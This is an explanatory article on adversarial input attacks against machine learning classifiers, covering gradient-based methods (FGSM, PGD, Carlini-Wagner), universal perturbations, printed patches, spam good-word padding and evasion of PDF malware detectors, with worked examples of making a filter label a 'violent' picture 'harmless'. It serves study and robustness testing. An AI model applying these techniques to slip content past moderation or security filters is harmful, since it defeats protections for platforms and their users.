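# Input attacks on machine learning: how patterns added to pictures change what a system sees

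## What is an input attack?

An input attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine learning system, made to alter its output. In the standard case, someone alters a photo too slightly for a person to notice, then uploads it to a social network. Before other users see the photo, the network may run it through a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "violent" or "harmless". The classifier gives the altered photo a different label from the original, and the network publishes it.

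A digital photo is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the brightness of its red, green and blue. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels, the example in Krishna's (2026) University of Washington lecture slides, is therefore a list of 1.44 million numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score per label. Slides from a computer vision course, Stanford CS231n (2025), write this function as f(x, W), where x is the picture and W is the set of weights that training has fixed. In their example, x has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the function returns ten scores, one for each possible label. The classifier chooses the label with the highest score. An input attack replaces x with x + δ, where δ is the attack pattern, the list of amounts added to each number. It leaves W unchanged, so the attacker does not need to break into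 the network's computers.

### A cat labelled guacamole

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye attacks Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 labels whose weights anyone can download. The input is a photo of a cat, cropped to 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 numbers), which the model labels correctly. Athalye chooses "guacamole" as the wrong label to aim for.

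An attacker uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how far the model is from giving the wanted answer. In Athalye's case, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "guacamole", so it falls towards zero as that probability nears 100%. The gradient is a list of how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly, and the attacker uses it to work out which way to nudge each value. After ten rounds of nudging, the loss was 4.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%. After a hundred rounds, it was 0.009, a probability of about 99%.

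The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Athalye set it at 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 118 to 122. People can't see a difference between the two cat pictures when the changes are that small.

The guacamole attack is targeted, because the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve and often enough for an uploader. If the filter blocks pictures labelled "violent", for example, an uploader can get a violent picture through by making the system give it any other label.

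Athalye's attack is also white-box, since it uses full access to the model to compute the gradient exactly. Someone attacking a social network's private filter normally has only black-box access and can at most submit pictures and see what happens to them. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add a gray-box category for cases in between, for instance when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. They acknowledge that the white-box case assumes a lot, but defend studying it as a test against the worst possible adversary. Black-box attackers can't compute the hidden model's gradient directly, so they often compute the pattern on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope for transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the hidden model.

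### Input attacks and poisoning

Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an input attack as "manipulating what is fed into the AI system" so that the output serves the attacker's goal. Comiter contrasts this with a poisoning attack, which corrupts the process that creates the system, usually through the training data. In Comiter's toy example, a face recognition lock should admit Alice and reject Bob. If someone swaps photos of Bob into the folder marked "Alice" before training, the lock will open for Bob. An input attack on the same lock would not change the training. Instead, Bob would wear glasses with a pattern on the frames computed to make the lock open.

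In terms of the function, poisoning changes W and an input attack changes x. A backdoor attack does both, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later adds it to an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and the input.

Comiter stresses that a highly accurate system is still open to input attacks, even if its data is clean and nobody has tampered with its code. In the cat example, the version of Inception v3 that Athalye used had the right label among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time, and the attack did not change that accuracy. Accuracy is averaged over ordinary pictures, which nobody chose with hostile intent, so it is weak evidence of how a system will handle pictures meant to fool it.

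### Aims and forms

Comiter lists three things an attacker may want. One is to cause damage, such as making a self-driving car ignore a stop sign and crash. Another is to hide something, as with the uploaded photo or, in Comiter's example, terrorist propaganda that gets past a content filter. The last is to degrade trust in a system until its owners switch it off. If a security camera raises the alarm at every stray cat, its owners will soon stop using it, and a real intruder can then enter undetected.

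Comiter classifies input attacks by whether a person can perceive the attack pattern and by whether the target is a physical object or a digital file.

| | Physical object | Digital file |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceivable** | Pieces of tape on a stop sign | Glasses superimposed on a photo of a celebrity |
| **Imperceivable** | A 3D-printed turtle whose shell pattern makes a classifier label it a rifle | A photo of a panda with faint noise over the whole image, which a classifier labels a monkey |

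The bottom left cell is the least certain. Comiter calls the turtle's pattern imperceivable in one place and "nearly invisible" in another, while *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a paper on attacking the camera lens instead of the object, counts it among attacks that anyone inspecting the object would notice. Sound is a better example for this cell. Comiter mentions tones that are too high for people to hear but that microphones pick up, so they can reach a voice assistant unnoticed.

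Physical attacks tend to be visible because their patterns must be coarse enough to survive the camera, which can lose fine detail when it turns the object into numbers. An attacker who submits a digital file bypasses the camera and can set each pixel value directly. Comiter puts photos on social networks in this easier group, which assumes that the platform passes the file to its classifier unchanged.

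Visible attacks can also work, because people ignore graffiti and worn signs. The taped stop sign, probably the most repeated example in the subject, is based on this idea. Comiter's version, in which a two-inch piece of white tape turns the sign into a green light, is an illustration, not a test result. Eykholt and colleagues ran the real experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier labeled it a speed limit sign, as intended, in 100% of lab images and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

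Those high numbers are for a classifier that only had to name the sign. The software in a car also has to find the sign in the scene, and *Adversarial camera stickers* cites an early test in which the stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Other researchers then designed patterns for detectors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that had shown transfer between models on four commercial car models from top-selling US brands. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, and tried to make the car miss the sign altogether. The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack method, surrogate model and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks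 are an unlikely explanation, because the team's versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original surrogate models.

Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from an unexpected design feature. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. A pattern that hides the sign in nine frames out of ten therefore fails, because one detection is enough. A fake sign benefits from the same feature, because it only has to fool the car once. The road tests do not support Comiter's claim that $1.50 worth of tape, spread over the largest intersections of big cities, could cripple the transportation system. But two combinations work every time, which is still a problem for the car in question.

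### From spam filters to PDF files

Attacks of this kind are older than modern image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and then to the spam filters of 2004.

A statistical spam filter of that time gave every word a weight, positive if the word turned up mostly in spam and negative if it turned up mostly in legitimate mail. It added up the weights and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. For the most popular type, the naive Bayes filter, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write the total as

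log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

where the first term reflects how common spam is overall and the sum runs over the features of the message, mostly its words. A spammer selling Viagra can hardly leave out what is for sale. But nothing stops the spammer from adding words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack.

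The good words are hard to find. Random words rarely work. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports that only 0.04% of spams padded with random words got through in his experiments two years earlier. He calls all such tricks "poisoning", but in Comiter's terms, padding a message to get it delivered is an input attack. Graham-Cumming got better results by using feedback. He sent 10,000 padded spams to a single user, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and learned from the successes a small set of words that would get a spam past the filter. Blocking remote images is enough to stop this.

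Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* tested adding common English words without any feedback. They took one short advertisement for a spyware remover and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. With 200, it passed them all. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant. One advertisement and two filters provide limited evidence, and Graham-Cumming relays the criticism that the test emails lacked most of the header information that real filters rely on. Still, Wittel and Wu's explanation of SpamBayes's behavior applies far beyond spam. They write that the filter did "exactly what it was designed to do", which was to pass messages with many good features and few bad ones.

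Lowd and Meek had much better data, with filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They compared public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam to find useful words without any feedback from the filters. Adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 did the same for a maximum entropy filter. Test queries cut the number of words needed to 29 for the naive Bayes filter, after about 62,000 queries, and to nine for the maximum entropy filter, after 69,000. Retraining the filters on padded spam roughly restored their performance, which helps as long as the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

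In these filters every word has a fixed weight, so a good word is good in any message, but most classifiers are more complex. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a method for attacking any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. The attacker computes the gradient of the score and changes the input in the direction that lowers it, staying within a set distance of the original. They tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files that worked by counting structural keywords. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only add keywords, up to a set limit. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector, but trained a surrogate on just 100 files it had labelled, did only slightly worse than one with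 full knowledge of it.

Neural networks seemed to hold up much better. Biggio and colleagues found that the score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, evasion became far more frequent. At least part of the networks' apparent strength therefore came from a weakness in the attack. They also applied the method to pictures, altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier took it for a 7, although to a person it barely resembled a 7.

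Biggio and colleagues, writing as security researchers, used the term "evasion". Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found a similar method for deep image networks, coined the term "adversarial examples". Both terms are used for the same family of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call the act an evasion attack and the altered input it produces an adversarial example, whether that input is a photo or a PDF file.

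## How is an attack pattern computed?

An attacker with white-box access computes a pattern by searching for a slight adjustment to a photo's pixel values that changes the label. Such an adjustment usually exists. Researchers developed the main search methods between 2013 and 2017. Serious testers no longer use most of these methods, but today's test suites reuse parts of them.

### The smallest change that works

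In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r that gives a picture x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f returns only the winning label, and m is the number of values in the picture. These values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. The size ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

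This is hard to solve directly, because the label gives no hint of progress. It stays the same until it suddenly switches. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) such that x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss falls as the model gets closer to answering l, as in Athalye's cat attack, and c is the price of changing the picture. If c is high, the search barely touches the picture and the label stays as it was. If c is low, the search gets the label it wants but changes the picture more than necessary. So the attacker solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c, and keeps the closest picture that has the wanted label. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest c that works. This seems to be a slip, because c multiplies the size of the change, so the closest picture should come from the largest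 c that works.)

This search is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible r. It would be if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss has many separate dips, and the search can settle in one that gives a larger r.

Szegedy and colleagues tested the approximation on AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results set off the boom in deep learning for images. Over 64 randomly chosen photos, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. In the examples they show, AlexNet labelled every altered photo "ostrich", including one of a dog. They report that for every network and picture they tested, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

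The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so computed patterns confuse these networks much more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed patterns with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to 0%. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the strength of the computed patterns, two small neural networks misclassified no more than 5% of digits.

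They also measured how much distortion it took to make each of six digit classifiers wrong on every picture. Five needed an average of 0.1 or less. The most resistant needed 0.14, but it was also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of ordinary digits.

### One step along the gradient

Solving this problem takes many rounds of computation for each picture. That was too slow for Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who wanted to produce adversarial examples in bulk and use them as training data. Their fast gradient sign method needs just one gradient per picture:

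η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the attack pattern, θ is the model's weights, and y is the correct label. J is the training loss, which measures how far the model is from the correct answer, so this time the attacker wants to increase it. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient ∇ₓJ is positive or negative. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Szegedy's method searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer, whereas this one limits the size of the change and aims to raise the loss as much as possible within that limit.

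A classifier with four pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose that it multiplies the pixel values by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and adds up the results, and that it labels the picture "violent" if the total is above zero and "harmless" otherwise. The picture is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), so the score is

0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.08

and the label is "violent". To lower the score, the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. With ε = 0.06, the picture becomes (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56), and the score is

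0.27 − 0.138 + 0.088 − 0.224 = −0.004

The label is now "harmless" because the four small changes all lower the score. Together they lower it by 0.06 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.084, slightly more than the 0.08 needed to change the label.

There are sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.06, and this is the only one that flips the label. The next best moves only the pixel with the smallest weight, the third, in the wrong direction, and it leaves the score at 0.02. Random noise fails because its changes mostly cancel out, and with thousands of pixels there is practically no chance that they all push the score the same way.

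Szegedy's definition of "smallest" would give a different pattern for the same picture. That pattern changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, by about −0.074, +0.044, −0.030 and +0.059. These changes bring the score to zero, and going slightly further in the same direction flips the label. The pattern's overall length is 0.109, shorter than the fast gradient sign pattern's 0.12, but it changes the first pixel by more than 0.06. Which pattern is better depends on whether the attacker wants to limit the total change or the largest single change. Neither measure matches human eyesight exactly.

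For a linear classifier like this one, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging pattern within the budget. For a neural network, the result is only an approximation, because the gradient describes the slope only at the original picture. The method still often works, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that networks behave almost linearly over short distances.

When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits with ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its answers. A small neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the patterns were plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget on the grounds that each pixel basically means "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

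The best-known example uses a much smaller budget, ε = 0.007. The pattern changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, gave a photo from "panda" to "gibbon". *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, gives the confidence as 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon. This is probably the panda that Comiter describes as labelled a monkey.

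Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change to the panda photo was made to the 32-bit numbers fed into the network, and was too small to alter the ordinary 8-bit version. Saving the altered photo as a normal image file would therefore have erased the pattern. The demonstration revealed something about the network, but it was not yet an attack that someone could upload to a website.

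### Many small steps

The gradient can change as the picture changes, so an attacker can recompute it along the way. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with repeating the fast gradient sign step several times at a smaller size. The attacker takes a step of size α, computes a new gradient at the new picture, and repeats. After each step, the attacker clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. This method is generally called projected gradient descent, where "projected" refers to the clipping. Athalye's cat attack is a version of it.

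In the four-pixel example, an attacker could take two steps of 0.04 with the same budget of 0.06. The first step gives (0.56, 0.44, 0.46, 0.54) and a score of 0.024, so the label is still "violent". The second would put each pixel 0.08 away from its starting value, which is over the budget, so the attacker clips the changes to 0.06. The picture is then (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56), with a score of −0.004. The single step gave the same result, because a linear classifier's weights are the same for every picture and so both of the smaller steps go in the same direction.

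In a neural network, the second gradient can differ from the first. Suppose that after the first step, raising the third pixel helps instead of lowering it. The second step then moves that pixel back from 0.46 to 0.50, while the other three reach their limits. A single big step would have left the third pixel too low, at 0.44.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard test for image classifiers. They started each run at a random point within the budget instead of at the original picture, and could repeat the attack from many starting points in case one failed. On MNIST, they typically used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos in ten categories, they used 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

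The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. It classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. One fast gradient sign step reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven smaller steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. The network was the same in every test, so a figure for robust accuracy means little unless we know which attack produced it.

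Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search would find stronger patterns by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a set of individual pictures. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, and none did far better than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much stronger patterns than projected gradient descent does. The evidence for this is reasonably good for the networks they tested, but the conjecture fails for networks whose gradients are misleading, and such networks already existed at the time.

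### Scores instead of probabilities

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy's question of the smallest change, but used a different measure of progress. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 100%. Earlier attacks had mostly worked with a loss based on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the gap between the raw scores:

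minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ )

Suppose the attacker wants the label "guacamole", which has a score of 2, while the leading label, "tabby", has a score of 9. Then f is 9 − 2 = 7. It falls as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The number κ sets how big a lead the attacker wants. With κ = 0, the search gains nothing from raising guacamole's score further once the two are equal, so it can then focus on making the change smaller. With κ = 5, the search aims for a lead of five points.

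Carlini and Wagner avoid probabilities because these barely change when the network is sure of its answer. Near the original picture, the gradient of the usual loss was about a millionth, whereas near the closest adversarial example it was about a half. No single value of c works in both places, because a value large enough to start the search later outweighs the goal of keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for f and found that the best produced changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was the loss earlier researchers had mostly recommended.

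They repeatedly halve the range of c to find the smallest value that still gives the wanted label. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w instead of the pixel values, so no clipping is needed.

The raw scores mattered a great deal against defensive distillation, a way of retraining networks that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the raw scores roughly a hundred times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to exactly zero, which left the earlier attacks with no direction in which to change the picture. The new attack, which used the raw scores, still found an adversarial example for every picture.

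Carlini and Wagner also compared their attack with the gradient sign methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos, using Inception v3, the network from Athalye's cat attack. Each figure in brackets is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
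| Gradient sign, many steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

For an uploader who only needs to remove the label "violent", a one-step attack works as well as any other method here. But it almost never produces a specific new label chosen from a thousand, even though the test allowed changes of any size.

One brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Carlini and Wagner write that they can give a picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one step. On average, this was enough for the easiest wrong label, but a random label took about one and a half steps and the least likely label about two and a half. All of these changes are far too small to see.

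They also guarded against the rounding problem that affected the panda. They rounded every pixel value before counting an attack as a success, because image files store whole numbers. If rounding spoiled the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this never failed. Because of all this precision, their attack on total change took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per picture.

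### One pattern for many pictures

The methods described so far need a new computation for every photo. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that changes the label of most pictures when added to them.

Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of sample pictures one at a time. If adding v already changes a picture's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push that picture over the nearest boundary between labels, and adds this to v. This step uses their earlier method, DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current picture, takes the shortest route to the nearest boundary, and repeats if the label has not changed. Whenever v exceeds a set size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to that limit. It keeps going through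 the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the pictures.

A single pattern can change a network's labels for most photos, even though adjusting the pattern for one photo could easily undo its effect on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photos, with changes limited to 10 of the 255 brightness steps, and tested them on 50,000 other photos. The pattern for each of six networks changed that network's label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the photos. Even a pattern computed from 500 photos, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand labels, changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of the photos.

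These percentages count every change of label, whether or not the original label was right. The attack is untargeted, meaning that no one chooses the new labels, but most photos ended up with one of a few dominant ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels take up especially large regions of the space of possible pictures. Going through the sample photos in a different order produced a clearly different pattern for the same network.

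A limit of 10/255 is five times the limit in the cat attack, and Akhtar and colleagues note that changes of this relative size are often slightly visible. But someone could compute the pattern once and share it, and other people could add it to their photos without access to the model or knowledge of how the pattern works.

### A patch that anyone can see

All these methods spread small changes over the whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced one region completely and left the rest alone. Pixels inside the patch can take any value, so the usual limit on how much pixels may change does not apply, and the main constraint is the patch's size.

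The attacker places the patch on a random photo, at a random position, size and angle, and computes how to change its pixels so that the classifier becomes more confident in the target label. Then the attacker does the same with another photo and another position, many times over. In symbols, the search maximises

E[ log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes patch p onto photo x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation, and E is the average over all these random choices. The result cannot depend on the background or on exact placement, since these kept changing during the search. That makes it suitable for printing. The attacker doesn't have to know what else will be in the scene.

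Brown and colleagues printed a patch designed to make classifiers output "toaster" and put it on a table next to a banana. The network VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into photos, which fooled the networks far less often than a patch of the same size. They argue that a classifier must choose one label even if the photo contains several things, so it learns to go by whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. They therefore expected that software that lists every object in a scene would report a toaster and still find the banana, but they did not test this.

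Brown and colleagues computed the patch on five networks whose weights they had. It also worked to some extent on a phone app whose network they could not access, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

Anyone can see the patch, but Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who notice the sticker may take it for art. They also made a version that looks like a tie-dyed peace sign, which kept much of the patch's effect.

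### What testers use now

An attacker needs only one pattern that works, but a developer measuring a model's robustness has a harder task, because a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. This happened with defensive distillation and in many later cases. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the trouble to how researchers used projected gradient descent. Researchers picked a fixed step size, which may not suit the model, and used a loss based on probabilities, which can become flat. For one CIFAR-10 model, the loss was so flat that almost every number in the gradient was zero. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant made the attack much more effective without changing any of the model's answers.

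Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with no settings to choose:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and restarts from the best picture so far.
- The second makes the same search with a different loss, which divides the gap between the raw scores by another gap between scores. Multiplying every score by a hundred therefore has no effect on it.
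- FAB, the third, looks for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy's method does.
- The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It makes up to 5,000 queries per picture and watches how the scores respond, so a model can't defeat it just by having useless gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The robust accuracy is the share of pictures still classified correctly after all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

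*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public ranking of models around AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness. Some older methods are still in use. For instance, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs the Carlini-Wagner attack alongside AutoAttack.

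Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a model is robust. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run a search while classifying, because no standard suite tests these reliably. For the models it includes, it also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and it lists the lower accuracy if one of them beats AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later method, the Margin Decomposition attack, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto gold standard, but proposes a special attack for defences that give the classifier extra dummy labels.

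An attack's success also depends on the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks, all with the same limit on computation. Each attack was scored by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The self-adjusting projected gradient descent from AutoAttack was among the best when run from one software library, scoring 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but scored only 26% when run from another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, and advise developers to check an attack's code before they trust its results.

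## Why can a change too small to see alter the answer?

Researchers agree on how to compute attack patterns, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after more than a decade of work there is still no consensus on why the patterns exist. The main proposed causes are the arithmetic of large inputs, the geometry of the space of pictures, the training data, and the way networks store what they have learned. These can all contribute, so the useful question is how much each one explains.

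These attacks do not require a complicated model. Three of the six digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked were linear. An average distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool one of them, about the same as the 0.058 needed for a small neural network. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in rare "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would almost never hit, and other researchers blamed the pockets on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Pockets cannot explain the attacks on linear classifiers, which have only flat boundaries between labels.

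### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. For a linear classifier with weights w, like the four-pixel one, an attack pattern η changes the score to

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attack moves the score by w·η. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the fast gradient sign pattern makes every product wᵢηᵢ equal to ε times the size of wᵢ, and the total is

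w·η = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget ε doesn't depend on how many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with every input added.

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the average weight has a size of 0.01 and that ε is 2/255, as in the cat attack. The computed pattern then moves the score by

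(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8

With the usual formula for turning a score into a probability, a shift of 11.8 can take "violent" from 99.7% to 0.3%.

The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, and what remains is typically about ε·m·√n if the weights are all of similar size, which is

(2/255) × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.03

The computed pattern is therefore about 388 times as effective as noise that changes every pixel by the same amount. With four pixels, it would be only twice as effective. People have little experience of spaces with thousands of dimensions, which is probably one reason the result seems strange.

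Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea in several ways. If noise mostly cancels, training a network on noisy pictures should protect it only a little. A digit classifier trained with random changes of ±ε still got 86.2% of adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for one trained normally. They also moved a digit along the attack direction and found that the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches rather than scattered pockets.

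Another test used a radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear model that gives a confident answer only when a picture is close to a stored prototype. Adversarial examples still made it wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. Its low confidence was therefore at least a sign that something was off. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions that both resisted attacks and fitted the training data.

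The linear explanation also accounts for different models making the same mistakes, since models trained on similar data should learn similar weights. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the neural network chose the same wrong label only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

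The linearity argument leaves a lot out for deep networks. A deep network can, at least in principle, give a constant answer around each training picture and still tell the pictures apart, which a linear classifier can't do. A deep network's vulnerability is therefore not mathematically inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. That explains why training might miss a more resistant solution, but it does not show that linearity is the only obstacle.

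Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks were close to linear, one large step should work about as well as many small ones. In Mądry and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, one large step caused most of the drop in accuracy, but many small steps lowered it clearly further, so the curves in the network's response matter too.

The formula ε·m·n also treats m, the size of the weights, as fixed. But the weights may get smaller as pictures get larger, and if they shrink in proportion to the number of inputs, the advantage of having more inputs disappears. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether larger pictures are easier to attack.

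### Are all pictures close to a boundary?

Geometric explanations start from a fact about spaces with many dimensions: if a region fills half of such a space, almost every point outside the region is very close to it. Some mathematicians have concluded that adversarial examples are unavoidable. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues considers pictures of one class, where the classifier gives that class's label to less than half of all possible pictures. The share of these pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, or that an attacker can push over a boundary, is at least

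1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

Here γ is the average squared change per pixel value, and U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the space, a measure of how tightly the class is packed. For n = 150,528 and γ = 0.0001, a change of about 2.6 brightness steps, the exponential is around 10⁻²¹. If U is moderate, almost every picture has an adversarial example.

U is large for real photos. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volume each class occupies in collections of vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. The volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. Smaller volumes mean higher densities, and at densities this high the theorem's guarantee drops below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that resists small changes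 to such photos, and one may well exist.

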